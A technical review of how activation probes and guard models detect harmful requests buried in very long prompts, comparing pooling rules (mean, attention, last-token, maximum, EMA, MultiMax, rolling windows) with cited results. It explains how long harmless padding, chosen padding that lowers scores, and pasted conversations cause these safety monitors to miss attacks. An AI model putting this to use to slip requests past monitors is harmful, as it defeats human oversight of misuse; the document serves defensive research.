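If the required gap grows with the logarithm of the length, one could build the logarithm into the probe. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) does this for attention inside models by multiplying every attention score by s·ln n, where n is the input length and s is a learned constant. Models trained this way from the start performed best on longer inputs, and switching an already trained model to the new function helped somewhat. In *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025), the same change improved passkey retrieval from long texts with almost every position-encoding method.

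The method would increase the invented attention probe's gap from 5 at 2,000 tokens to 9.1 at one million. The harmful tokens would then hold 15% of the weight instead of 0.3%, and the pooled score would be 0.18, just above the threshold. But none of these papers tests the idea on a probe, and it is unclear how fast the multiplier should grow.

*Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a simplified model to derive that the multiplier on attention scores should grow in proportion to ln n. If it grows more slowly, all tokens end up pointing in the same direction, and if it grows faster, they stop exchanging information. For random tokens in d dimensions, *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) derives n^(2/(d − 1)) instead. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida,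 2026) reconciles such results by showing that the right rate depends on how many competitors lie close to the top score. In its experiments, Qwen-7B-Chat predicted text beyond its training length best when the multiplier grew roughly as (ln n)² or slightly faster. When a small GPT model learned a separate multiplier for each position, the growth was closer to √(ln n). Between 10,000 and one million tokens, (ln n)² growth widens every gap between scores by 125%, while √(ln n) growth widens it by 22%.

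A developer would therefore have to find out how the attention scores of harmless tokens are distributed in long prompts before choosing a rule. This would require only long harmless prompts and an idea of how high harmful tokens score, so the developer would not need long attacks.

Widening the gaps also increases the lead of any harmless token that already outranks the harmful ones. Veličković and colleagues found that on large sets the wrong item often had the highest score, so they advise against making a trained head as sharp as possible. Adjusting the sharpness to each input instead raised accuracy from 53.8% to 57.7% at 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% at 16,384. At maximum sharpness, all the weight goes to the top-scoring token, so the weighted average just selects that token.

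### What attention probes did in practice

Kramár and colleagues write that softmax weighting "suffers from overtriggering on long contexts", meaning that it flags harmless prompts. But in their results, the softmax probe raised no false alarms on long harmless prompts and missed many harmful ones. The statement may refer to an earlier experiment, or "overtriggering" may be a slip for "undertriggering". A softmax probe could in principle overtrigger if some tokens in the padding had both high attention scores and high token scores. Dilution better describes the published results, and the researchers mention it a few lines later when they explain why they replaced the weighted average with a maximum.

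Learned weights helped a little on those prompts, but they do not always help. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) trained probes to recognise unsafe completions, which are a model's replies to prompts. A single-head attention probe did consistently worse than a linear probe with a plain average on two safety datasets, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat. After the researchers gave the rarer class more weight in training, the two probes performed similarly on short BeaverTails completions, but the attention probe remained substantially worse on long ones. On Toxic-chat, the largest remaining gap was at middle lengths.

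They suspect that the training data had too few unsafe completions for the attention probe to learn which tokens to weight. A mean probe doesn't have to learn this, only which features suggest harm, while an attention probe has to learn both and can learn the weighting only from unsafe examples. If it learns the weighting badly, δ can be negative, and the harmful tokens then get even less weight than in a plain average. Giving the rarer class more weight did not close the gap, but it improved the attention probe considerably and did not help the mean probe overall, which supports this explanation.

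The result depends on the probes' unusual input, a list of 600 angles between each activation and those of fixed reference examples. When probes read activations directly, attention and mean pooling performed about equally well. The experiment also involved no jump in length, since training and test completions came from the same datasets. It therefore does not reproduce the Gemini failure, but it shows that an attention probe can have trouble finding the relevant tokens even in texts of similar length to its training texts.

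## Why the last token can lose it too

A last-token probe does not average over tokens, so harmless tokens cannot dilute its score directly. But it reads only the final activation, so it can detect a request 900,000 tokens earlier only if the language model has carried information about the request to that activation. The model does this through softmax attention, which was trained mainly to predict the next token.

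### What reaches the final activation

The last token's activation at a given layer is a sum of the token's own embedding and the outputs of every attention and feed-forward block up to that layer. Feed-forward blocks work on one token at a time, so only attention brings in information from elsewhere. Each attention head computes a weighted average of vectors, called values, from all the tokens so far. Suppose one harmful token holds the weight α in that average, and u is a direction that indicates harm. Bansal and colleagues prove that

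output along u ≤ α·h + (1 − α)·m

where h is the harmful token's value along u and m is the highest value of any other token. If h = 10 and m = 0, a weight of one half lets through at most 5. A weight of 0.3%, as in the earlier million-token example, lets through at most 0.03. They state the result for tokens that a model generates while reasoning, but the same algebra holds for the last token of a prompt.

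This limit applies to one head in one layer, but information can also pass through intermediate tokens over several layers. If the request opens the prompt, the request's final token can hold a summary of it that the code afterward cannot change. The last token of the prompt then has to attend to that summary, or to a later token that has copied it. Some token along the way must still give the request appreciable attention weight.

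Whether the last token carries information about the request probably depends on how useful that information is for predicting the next token. In the middle of a pasted source file, the next token depends mostly on the nearby code. After the markers that open the assistant's turn, the next token begins the answer, so it depends more on what the user asked. A last-token probe should therefore do better after those markers than at the end of the pasted text. Even there, the last token may carry only the request's general topic, such as databases, which may be enough to begin an answer but not enough to tell an attack from a defence.

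A request at the end of the prompt is close to the last token, but its own activations form after a million tokens of code and may differ from those in the training prompts. A request in the middle has this problem and is also far from the last token.

I found no published test of a trained last-token probe on the same attacks at increasing lengths, so the evidence that such probes fail on long prompts is indirect. Ronchetti's audit of kNNGuard is the closest to such a test. Most of the other evidence comes from complete language models.

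### Guard models on long inputs

A guard model typically gives its verdict as the next word after the input. It therefore depends on the last position much as a last-token probe does, except that its developers have trained the whole model for the task. Chen and colleagues took the passages for their dilution tests from 17 safety benchmarks and placed them at five positions in the filler. They repeated the tests with other kinds of filler on six of their 15 guard models. Lengths are in words.

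| Text around the unsafe passage | Guard models | Detected at about 250 words | Detected at about 32,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 15 | 76.04% | 25.10% |
| Copies of the unsafe passage | 15 | 85.41% | 67.50% |
| Real chat conversations | 6 | 68.7% | 27.3% |
| Source code | 6 | 83.7% | 49.0% |
| Chinese Wikipedia | 6 | 71.7% | 38.7% |

Detection fell by 51 points when the unsafe passage was padded with Wikipedia text, but by only 18 when it was padded with copies of itself. Copies keep the unsafe share of the text from shrinking, so the researchers attribute most of the loss to dilution. But repetition also puts a copy right before the verdict at every length, so the comparison doesn't show whether detection fell because the passage made up less of the text or because it was farther from the verdict.

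For user prompts of about 250 words, the guard models detected passages at the start or end 6.67 percentage points more often than passages further in. At 16,000 words the gap was 30.88 points. At 32,000 words, however, detection of passages at the very end fell from 55.49% to 31.27%, even though they were close to the verdict. Some guard models had also stopped producing valid answers by then, which may explain part of the fall.

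As with the Gemini probes, the errors were mostly misses. The share of harmless texts that the guard models classified correctly fell by only 1.3 points on average between the shortest and longest inputs. The drop in detection varied widely between models. WildGuard's detection rate fell from 86% to 0.09%, although about 40% of its outputs at the longest length were unreadable and counted as errors. The rate for GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, a 20-billion-parameter model, fell only from 84% to 69%. At least some models can therefore still detect most harmful texts from the last position after 32,000 words.

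### The attention behind the verdict

Chen and colleagues then measured how much attention the last token gave to the unsafe passage in six of the guard models, averaged over all heads and layers. As the text grew from 250 to 32,000 words, that attention fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1. The passage's weight in a plain average over the tokens would have fallen far more, because the text grew 128-fold.

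On unsafe inputs, the score for "unsafe" still fell relative to the score for "safe" in all six models as inputs got longer, and in several it was often the lower of the two. When copies of the unsafe passage filled the input, attention to unsafe text rose with length and the scores showed no consistent decline. The analysis is therefore consistent with the drop in detection from dilution, but it does not explain why detection also fell by 18 points in the test with copies.

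Attention, scores and detection rates moved together even after the researchers controlled for length, with partial correlations of 0.56 to 0.83 across 48 combinations of model and length. They do not treat this as proof of cause. Two interventions give stronger evidence:

- They hid everything except the unsafe passage and the template. On inputs of 8,000 words or more, detection rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they showed the model an equal amount of random filler instead, it still flagged 24.0% of the inputs, so some of its original detections may not have depended on the passage.
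- They multiplied the last token's attention to the passage by eight in the 5% of heads that most consistently favoured it. Detection rose by 6.4 points, while the same change in randomly chosen heads had almost no effect.

The second intervention recovered less than a third as much as the first. Weak attention in those heads seems to be only part of the cause, or at least strengthening it after training doesn't fully fix the problem.

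The selected heads lie mostly between 40% and 70% of the way through the network. If the same is true of the model a probe monitors, a last-token probe at the halfway layer would miss any information the later heads bring in. The guard models also benefited from extra training, which the model read by a last-token probe has not had. When the researchers ran the same inputs through the models that the guard models were trained from, largely the same heads favoured the unsafe passage, but they gave it less attention. At 32,000 words, the guard models' strongest heads gave it 1.8 to 5.3 times as much attention as in the original models.

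### Cutting the input or sharpening attention

Chen and colleagues propose two fixes that require no retraining. Chunked detection cuts the input into pieces of 64 to 512 words, runs the guard model on each and flags the input if any piece is flagged. Attention-head sharpening divides the attention scores in selected heads by a number below 1, which widens the gaps between them. The settings come from a lookup table, fitted on part of the benchmark, and depend on the input length and whether the text is a prompt or a response.

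On the held-out part of the benchmark, chunking raised the average F1 score from 64.86 to 82.03, and sharpening raised it to 76.41. (F1 combines the share of unsafe texts detected with the share of flags that are correct; 100 is perfect.) At 32,000 words, chunking raised the score from about 40 to 79. Chunking also raised the false-alarm rate from 16.92% to 29.40%, since each additional piece is another chance to flag a harmless text. On the shortest inputs, every chunk size tested did slightly worse than no chunking.

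The repairs also improved detection of attacks the table had not been fitted to. Many-shot jailbreaking fills a long prompt with examples of harmful exchanges before the final request. Detection of these prompts rose from 74% to 100% with chunking and to 80% with sharpening. Detection of harmful requests hidden in long harmless texts rose from 65% to 81% with chunking and to 75% with sharpening.

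Neither repair suits a last-token probe well. To chunk the input, the developer would have to run the monitored model again on every piece, which takes roughly as much compute as reading the prompt a second time. Sharpening the heads would alter the model's answers to users unless the developer did it in a separate pass. Either extra pass would eliminate most of the probe's compute savings.

### Finding harmful sentences in a list

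Detection can suffer at much shorter lengths. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) gave three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters numbered lists of sentences and asked for the numbers of the harmful ones. The lists ran from 600 to 6,000 tokens and mixed harmless sentences with toxic comments, offensive language or hate speech. The models found a smaller share of the harmful sentences as the lists grew. They generally found those at the beginning most reliably, and found explicit abuse more consistently than implied abuse.

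The same models had found 70% to 98% of the harmful sentences when they saw each one alone, partly because they flagged too many sentences. On one dataset, only 28% of the sentences Llama 3 flagged were toxic. When the sentences were in a list, the share it flagged was closer to the true share, but it often chose the wrong ones. The researchers suggest that seeing sentences in a list helps the model estimate roughly how many are harmful, but doesn't help it find them.

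The paper is inconsistent about how the share of harmful content affects performance. Its abstract reports the best results when a quarter of the prompt is harmful, but in its detailed results for Llama 3, performance keeps improving up to one half. In both, sparse harmful content is harder to find. The task is also stricter than flagging a whole prompt, which requires a monitor to notice only one of several harmful sentences. The two tasks are equally strict when the prompt contains a single harmful sentence.

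### Asking about harm at the end

The suffix probe of Cunningham and colleagues makes information about harm more useful at the last token. The developer appends a passage of about 90 words instructing the model to review the whole dialogue for information that could enable biological harm, including content buried in other text, disguised as fiction or written in code words. The passage ends with the first words of an answer, "The dialog was", and the probe reads the activation at the end of this phrase. The model's next word would be its verdict, so predicting the next token is almost the same task as detecting harm. The probe also reads the same kind of token every time, however the user's prompt ends.

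The researchers estimate that the suffix requires 3% of the main model's computation, compared with an illustrative 0.1% for the EMA probe, which smooths token scores and takes the highest. The suffix also adds a delay, because the model has to process it before the probe can give a score. The suffix probe performed about as well as the EMA probe, and both performed between classifiers that use 2% and 9% as much computation as the main model. The EMA probe was the better first stage for a two-stage system because it uses less computation.

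The compute comparison should look different on very long prompts, because the suffix stays about 90 words long. If the model reuses its computation for the prompt, the suffix adds well under 0.1% to the compute needed to read a million tokens. Performance at that length is unknown, since the study doesn't break down its results by input length.

The suffix changes which information the last token draws from earlier tokens, but it can't change what those tokens encode, because the model processes them before it reaches the question about harm. The last token must also give the harmful passage enough weight among all the others. Bansal and colleagues found that letting a model generate reasoning tokens before it answered helped on short inputs but hardly at all on long ones, so extra tokens at the end don't necessarily restore access to distant text. They got better results by briefly retraining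 the model's query weights for each input, which changes how much each token attends to the others. Nobody appears to have tried this with a probe.

In the Gemini study, Kramár and colleagues also gave the long attacks to full Gemini models with an instruction to detect misuse. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6.06% of the long attacks and 8.58% of the short ones, while the smaller Flash Lite missed 55.41% and 11.37%. A capable model can therefore still detect misuse after a million tokens. But the instruction came before the text, so the models could look for misuse as they read. With a suffix, the monitored model sees the question only after it has read the text. Moving the question to the front would change the input the model uses to answer the user.

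### When the signal arrives in a different form

Even if attention carries the information to the last token, a probe may misread it there. Lampinen and colleagues' conversation experiments isolate this problem fairly well, because their classifier read the activation at the answer token, directly after the question, so attention didn't have to carry the information far. The classifier's scores still reversed when the preceding conversation had changed the role the model was playing.

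The reversal appeared about a third of the way through the network, as soon as the classifier could detect factuality reliably, and persisted in later layers, so a developer could not avoid it by choosing another layer. It also occurred when the researchers replayed a conversation written by another model, so an attacker could probably cause it by pasting one in. A science-fiction story that the prompt clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect. Scores for general science questions stayed steady, so a longer context alone was not enough to cause the reversal.

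*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad et al., 2026) reports a similar problem with probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. Probes trained on one set of tasks often failed on another, although new linear probes trained on the second set worked well. The information was still in the activations, but the old probes read the wrong directions. Retraining on long prompts would help a last-token probe that fails for this reason, but it could not recover a signal that never reached the last token.

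### Last-token and mean readings compared

Stacey and colleagues also compared several ways of reading a text, using small neural networks as probes on middle-layer activations from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The scores in the table measure how well a probe ranks unreliable answers, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. The last column averages the scores from two tests on data outside the training distribution.

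| Activations used | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the model's answer | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Last token of the answer | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Random token of the answer | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Average over the prompt | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Last token of the prompt | 0.46 | 0.16 |

Within the answer, the average and the last token were almost equally good on familiar data, but on unfamiliar data the average held up better and the last token did no better than a random one. Within the prompt, the last token was clearly better than the average on both kinds of data, but it was no more robust, since both lost about two thirds of their score on unfamiliar data. The model prepares its answer at the last token of the prompt, so it makes sense to look for signs of uncertainty there. Harmfulness is a property of the request itself, so the last token may not have the same advantage in detecting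 it.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared reading the last token with averaging over tokens to detect truthfulness and sentiment in three models. Reading the last token gave AUROCs between 0.957 and 0.983. Averaging was worse for truthfulness by 0.007 to 0.016 and slightly better for sentiment, though the gains were not statistically significant. They suggest that averaging does not hurt sentiment detection because sentiment is spread over the whole review. All the texts were short, with reviews cut at 120 words, so these small differences are weak evidence of how the methods would compare on a million-token prompt.

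Their other comparison is more relevant to repairing a last-token probe. They scored every token with the direction fitted at the last token and took the highest score. AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.10 in all six combinations of model and concept. Activations in the middle of a text differ in mean and spread from those at the end, so a direction that separates the classes at the last token may not separate them elsewhere.

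A developer whose last-token probe misses long attacks therefore cannot count on fixing it by applying the same weights to every token in the prompt. Fitting the direction to averaged activations and then taking the highest token score was never better than the last token in these tests either. Sadeghi and Becker did not fit a direction to individual tokens from all positions, which might have worked better. Cunningham and colleagues successfully applied a direction trained on averages to single tokens. However, they penalised large weights 100 times more strongly than for their last-token probe, because scores vary much more between tokens than averages do between prompts.

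## Why taking the highest score trades misses for false alarms

A probe can avoid dilution by judging a prompt on its most suspicious token alone:

f_max = max(s_1, s_2, …, s_n)

Adding harmless tokens cannot lower this maximum as long as the existing token scores stay the same. In the invented attack, where 40 tokens score 4 and the rest score −0.5, f_max is 4 at both 100 tokens and one million tokens. The mean falls to −0.4998 at one million tokens.

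*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares pooling rules for probes that detect hallucinations. Taking the maximum gave the highest average AUROC in all six test conditions. On Mistral-Nemo, its lead over the mean grew from 8.1 to 12.1 points when the limit on answer length rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens.

Taking the maximum score works poorly when the evidence is spread through the text. When McKenzie and colleagues used probes to detect high-stakes conversations, the maximum probe came close to the mean and attention probes only on a set of medical dialogues. They suggest that the label often depends on every token of a conversation, but that in the medical dialogues it may depend on specific words.

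### Smoothing before taking the highest score

A plain maximum lets one freak token decide the result. The EMA probe, which Cunningham and colleagues introduced in their 2025 study, reduces this risk by smoothing. Developers train it exactly like a mean probe. In use, it converts each token score to a probability c_t = σ(s_t) and computes an exponential moving average:

E_t = α·c_t + (1 − α)·E_(t−1), with E_0 = 0

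The pooled score is the highest E_t. The researchers chose α = 0.5 because it worked best in early experiments, so each smoothed value lies halfway between the previous one and the new probability. For an invented prompt of eight tokens:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Smoothed value | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.46 |

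The isolated 0.90 at token 3 raises the smoothed value only to 0.49, but the run of high probabilities from token 5 to token 7 raises it to 0.82, which becomes the prompt's score. The plain average is 0.50. If another 992 tokens with a probability of 0.10 follow, the average falls to 0.10, but the EMA score stays at 0.82.

An α of 0.5 smooths the scores only lightly. If tokens vary independently, it reduces noise about as much as averaging three tokens. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues got the best results by averaging about 16 tokens during training, which corresponds to an α of about 0.12. They trained their probe differently, so 0.12 isn't necessarily better for the original EMA probe.

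The formula that Kramár and colleagues give for the Gemini study smooths the raw scores s_t instead of the probabilities. This choice wouldn't affect a plain maximum, because the sigmoid preserves order, but it does affect a smoothed one. A probability cannot exceed 1, so when probabilities are smoothed, a single token can raise the smoothed value from near 0 to at most 0.5, and passing a threshold of 0.9 takes at least four suspicious tokens close together. Raw scores have no upper limit, so a single token can raise the smoothed score much further. Among tokens that score −2, one token scoring 12 raises it to 5, which a run of tokens scoring 4 could never reach. If the team ran the formula as printed, its smoothing gave less protection against outliers than Anthropic's.

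In Anthropic's tests, the EMA probe performed better than a classifier that used 2% as much compute as the main model, but worse than one that used 9%. The mean probe performed worse than the smallest classifier. But Anthropic measured performance with a form of AUROC, which covers a range of thresholds, so the results cannot show whether one threshold works for both short and long prompts.

### One maximum for each head

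The MultiMax probe of Kramár and colleagues takes several maxima and adds them up. With y_j again the activation after the probe's small neural network, and v_h the learned vector of head h,

f_MultiMax = max_j(v_1 · y_j) + … + max_j(v_H · y_j)

Each head's highest score can come from a different token, and those tokens can be far apart. Suppose one head responds to databases and another to breaking into things. A request to break into a database might score 3 on each, for a total of 6. A harmless repository with a database module in one file and a lock-picking game in another could also score 6.

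Developers can train with this maximum from the start, or train an attention probe and switch to the maximum afterwards. The choice determines which token scores the training corrects. With p as the predicted probability of harm, the loss pushes on a head's token score with strength

- (p − label)·α_j in an attention probe, where α_j is the token's attention weight
- p − label for the highest-scoring token in a MultiMax probe, and zero for all others.

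For example, a harmless token with a score of 8 and an attention weight of 0.001 adds only 0.008 to the attention probe's pooled score, so training does little to lower its score. After the switch to the maximum, the attention weights no longer matter and the token counts as 8. Training with the maximum would have pushed that score down.

Such training is difficult because each head learns from only one token per prompt. If an uninformative token in an attack happens to score highest at the start, training raises its score further. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues report optimisation problems of this kind when training on the highest score so far at each point in the exchange. They tried introducing the maximum gradually, but got better results by keeping a loss at every position and giving the most weight to positions where the probe was most confident of harm.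 Their test exchanges were at most 20,000 tokens long.

### How false alarms accumulate

A maximum also picks up the worst mistake the probe makes anywhere in a harmless prompt. Suppose each of m positions exceeds the threshold with probability p (now the chance of a false alarm at one position), independently of the others. The prompt escapes a flag only if every position stays below the threshold, so the false-alarm rate is

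1 − (1 − p)^m

If each position independently has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 0.1% for a prompt with 1,000 positions and 63% for a prompt with one million. Keeping it at 1% for a million positions would require a per-position chance of about one in 100 million.

Real tokens are not independent, which usually makes the increase smaller. If tokens exceed the threshold in blocks of ten, a million tokens give only 100,000 independent chances of a false alarm, and the rate is 9.5% instead of 63%. The errors can also be concentrated in a few prompts. Suppose one token in 100,000 exceeds the threshold in a tenth of codebases, and none do in the rest. The average p is still one in a million, and the false-alarm rate at 1,000 tokens is still about 0.1%, but at one million tokens it is only 10%.

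One can also ask how high the harmless maximum climbs. For n independent scores with a normal distribution, the highest lies roughly

√(2 ln n)

standard deviations above the average. This gives 3.7 at 1,000 tokens and 5.3 at one million. The exact averages are somewhat lower, at 3.2 and 4.9. A thousandfold increase in length therefore raises the maximum by only about 1.6 standard deviations, but that is enough to ruin a fixed threshold.

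In the invented example, token scores again have a standard deviation of 1, with a mean of −0.5 for harmless tokens and 4 for the 40 harmful ones. With a threshold of 3.76, a maximum probe flags 1% of harmless prompts at 1,000 tokens but practically all of them at one million. Raising the threshold to 5.11 restores the 1% rate, and the probe still catches 99.7% of the million-token attacks. The mean probe caught 1.6% when its threshold was reset for the same 1% rate.

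This result depends on how often extreme scores occur. If harmless scores have exponential tails instead of normal ones, with the same standard deviation, the average maximum rises by 4.9 standard deviations between 1,000 and one million tokens, to about 9.2. That is well above the usual scores of the harmful tokens in the example.

### What the Gemini probes did

Kramár and colleagues used short prompts both to train all four probes in the table and to set their thresholds. The last column shows results on harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

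| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short harmless coding prompts flagged | Long harmless coding prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMA | 11.37% | 1.73% | 1.01% | 13.55% | 75.41% |
| Attention-trained, scored with MultiMax | 8.35% | 0.0% | 1.88% | 43.97% | 70.49% |
| MultiMax-trained | 15.31% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.76% | 3.28% |
| MultiMax-trained, 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.84% |

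The mean and attention probes missed most long attacks but flagged at most 0.5% of long harmless prompts. Probes that take the highest score had the opposite problem, and even the MultiMax-trained probe with the fewest false alarms flagged about one in 13 long harmless prompts. The harmless validation prompts also contained no coding requests, so the team set the thresholds without seeing how high ordinary code could score.

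False alarms grew far less than the independence formula predicts. If the short harmless prompts averaged 1,000 tokens, the EMA probe's false alarm rate should have risen from 1.01% to nearly 100% at 900,000 tokens, but it rose to only 13.55%. By the same formula, one long prompt was as likely to set off a false alarm as a group of about 14 independent short ones for the EMA probe, 27 for the MultiMax-trained probe, 31 for the attention-trained probe and 150 for the probe with 20 heads. This fits the idea that suspicious tokens cluster in certain codebases.

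The low miss rates on long attacks may overstate how well the probes recognised the requests. A probe that flags 82% of harmless long prompts would flag many attacks because of the padding alone. The EMA probe's score is roughly the higher of the request's score and the padding's. If the long requests were as hard to detect as the short ones and the padding were ordinary code, the probe should therefore have missed about 9.8% of the long attacks, but it missed 1.73%. The requests in the long attacks came from a separate set and may have been easier to detect, or the repositories in those attacks may have contained more security-related code than those in the harmless prompts.

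### Mismatched training and extra heads

The two probes that the team trained with some kind of average and then scored with a maximum wrongly flagged over 70% of the security conversations, while the two trained with the maximum flagged under 10%. These conversations are full of words that also occur in attacks. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) attributes similar false alarms to a few high-scoring keywords. Training with the maximum seems to have kept the probes from giving such words high scores in harmless text. Kramár and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it follows from the way the two kinds of training correct token scores.

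Variation between seeds supports the same conclusion. The mean probe's weighted test error hardly varied across the 100 seeds, but with EMA pooling the error had a median of 0.084 and a minimum of 0.047. Training on averages thus produced probes that performed almost equally when their scores were averaged but differed considerably in their highest scores. Choosing by validation error didn't help, as it selected an EMA probe with an error of 0.086, slightly worse than the median.

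Mismatched training cannot explain the 82.14% for the probe with 20 heads, because the team trained and scored it with the same rule. The cause may be that the probe adds up each head's maximum, and every maximum rises with prompt length. If the heads' errors are independent, the resulting rise in harmless prompts' total scores is proportional to the number of heads, while the variation between prompts grows only with the square root of that number. Doubling the heads would then make the rise about 1.4 times as large relative to the variation, pushing more long harmless prompts past a threshold set on short ones.

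This is conjecture, but it is consistent with the team's tests on Gemma 2 9B, which involved no change in length. MultiMax probes with 10 and 20 heads both had a median AUROC of 0.979 in those tests, so the extra heads did not hurt performance.

Chance may also have affected the results. MultiMax probes varied widely between seeds, and the table shows one chosen seed for each type. For the MultiMax-trained probe without the extra heads, the chosen seed had a weighted test error of 0.054, while the median was 0.076 and the best was 0.029. The paper says a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a miss, but the published errors match a weighting of 25 times. Using the 25-fold weighting, and assuming its other errors were the same as the chosen probe's, the best seed would have flagged only about 2% of the long harmless prompts.

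### What a higher threshold changed

The team's second evaluation used higher thresholds, but perhaps also different seeds, so the changes don't necessarily come from the threshold alone.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless coding prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMA | 18.10% | 4.76% | 4.19% |
| Attention-trained, scored with MultiMax | 24.13% | 2.16% | 3.82% |
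| MultiMax-trained | 16.71% | 3.90% | 3.33% |
| MultiMax-trained, 20 heads | 18.33% | 0.87% | 23.40% |

The attention-trained probe's false alarms on long prompts fell from 43.97% to 3.82%, and it still caught nearly 98% of the long attacks. Its scores must therefore have ranked most long attacks above most long harmless prompts, unlike the mean probe's. But it now missed almost a quarter of the short attacks, up from about a twelfth. A short prompt has fewer chances to produce a high score, so a threshold high enough to limit false alarms over a million tokens is too strict for a single question.

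### An automated search that also found the maximum

Kramár and colleagues also searched for better probes with AlphaEvolve, a system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite programs and keeps the best ones. AlphaEvolve started from an attention probe and tried about 2,500 designs. Early on, it arrived at MultiMax with one addition, a learned weight for each head's maximum. The final design also uses each head's lowest score, learned gates on the scores, and penalties on large or overlapping weights.

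In the main evaluation, the early design missed 7.79% of long attacks and flagged 1.11% of long harmless prompts, while the final design missed 4.76% and flagged 1.72%. Both raised far fewer false alarms than any probe in the first table, so taking a maximum does not always cause as many as those results suggest. However, the search had some information about long prompts. The team trained the candidates on short prompts, but their errors on long ones counted towards the score that guided the search, according to an appendix.

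The learned weights also make it possible for extra text to lower the score. If a head responds to ordinary code and has a negative weight, a repository raises that head's maximum and so lowers the total. This would help prevent false alarms, but an attacker could also use the right padding to lower a request's score. It is unknown whether the probes learned such weights. With the second weighting, the final design missed 30.30% of the long attacks, far more than any probe in the second table.

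## Scoring short windows and requiring several to agree

A maximum can rest on one freak token, and an average over the whole prompt loses a short harmful passage. A compromise is to average over a short stretch of neighbouring tokens and keep the highest of these averages. Text classifiers built on convolutional networks have long worked this way, and McKenzie and colleagues brought the idea to activation probes as the max-of-rolling-means probe. With windows of T tokens, the pooled score is

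f_roll = max over i of (s_i + s_(i+1) + … + s_(i+T−1)) / T

The window moves one token at a time, so a prompt of n tokens contains n − T + 1 overlapping windows. McKenzie and colleagues used T = 40. On their high-stakes conversations, which were at most about 4,000 tokens long, the probe did worse than the mean and attention probes. Like the plain maximum, it came close to them only on one set of medical dialogues. The researchers say both methods did worse because the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of it.

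The training data may have contributed. The synthetic samples were about 20 to 200 words long, and the shortest would fit inside a single window. For those samples, a rolling mean is the same as an ordinary mean, so the probe learns nothing from them about choosing among windows.

### Attention inside a ten-token window

Kramár and colleagues shortened the window to ten tokens and replaced the plain average inside it with an attention-weighted one. Their rolling attention probe has ten heads by default. As in the ordinary attention probe, each head gives token j an attention score r_j and a token score s_j. For the window that ends at token t, a head computes

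A_t = (α_(t−9)·s_(t−9) + … + α_t·s_t) / (α_(t−9) + … + α_t)

and the probe keeps the highest A_t. The weights α_j come from a softmax over the whole prompt, which seems to bring back the dilution of the ordinary attention probe. But every α_j is e^(r_j) divided by the same sum over all n tokens, and that sum cancels between the top and the bottom of the fraction. A token's weight within its window is therefore

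e^(r_j) / (e^(r_(t−9)) + … + e^(r_t))

which depends on ten tokens, however long the prompt is. For a single token to hold half the weight in a prompt of a million tokens, its attention score has to exceed the others by 13.8. In a window of ten, a lead of 2.2 is enough, and short training prompts can easily teach that.

Suppose two prompts each have 1,000 tokens, and ordinary code in them scores −0.5 per token. One prompt contains an attack of ten adjacent tokens that score 3 each. The other is harmless but contains one odd token that scores 6. Attention is equal across the tokens in each window, and the threshold is 1.

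| Prompt | Mean | Maximum | Best ten-token window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, ten tokens at 3 | −0.47 | 3 | 3 |
| Harmless, one token at 6 | −0.49 | 6 | 0.15 |

The mean probe flags neither prompt, the maximum probe flags both, and only the window probe classifies both correctly. A new threshold would not fix the maximum probe, because it scores the harmless prompt higher than the harmful one. It would not reliably fix the mean probe either, because the two scores differ by less than 0.03 and ordinary variation between codebases would be much larger than that.

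The protection against odd tokens depends on how good the learned attention is. If the odd token's attention score is 2.2 above its neighbours', it gets half the weight, and its window scores 2.75 instead of 0.15. A word like "exploit" could well receive that much attention in a harmless file.

Scoring windows slows the rise in false alarms with prompt length but doesn't stop it, because longer prompts contain more windows. In the earlier example of harmless scores with a standard deviation of 1, a single-token maximum needed a threshold of 3.76 at 1,000 tokens and 5.11 at one million to keep false alarms at 1%. The average of ten independent scores has a standard deviation smaller by a factor of √10, so thresholds of 0.85 and 1.27 are enough. Ten consecutive harmful tokens that score 4 each have an average far above both thresholds, so one threshold can work for both lengths. Averaging does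 little when tokens share the same error, as can happen in real code when a whole harmless security module scores high.

The paper gives the formula for one head and doesn't make clear whether each head keeps its own best window or all ten share one. If each keeps its own, the repository with a database module in one file and a lock-picking game in another could trigger a false alarm from the two files combined. A shared window would prevent this.

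### Results on the long Gemini prompts

Kramár and colleagues trained the rolling attention probe only on short prompts and applied the window rule during training. When they used the probe, they tried pooling with the window average and with the MultiMax rule, which adds up each head's highest token score. The last row of the table shows the final design from the AlphaEvolve search.

| Probe and pooling in use | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Attacks rewritten as narratives missed |
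|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling attention, window average | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% | 42.46% |
| Rolling attention, MultiMax | 8.12% | 1.73% | 1.85% | 22.97% |
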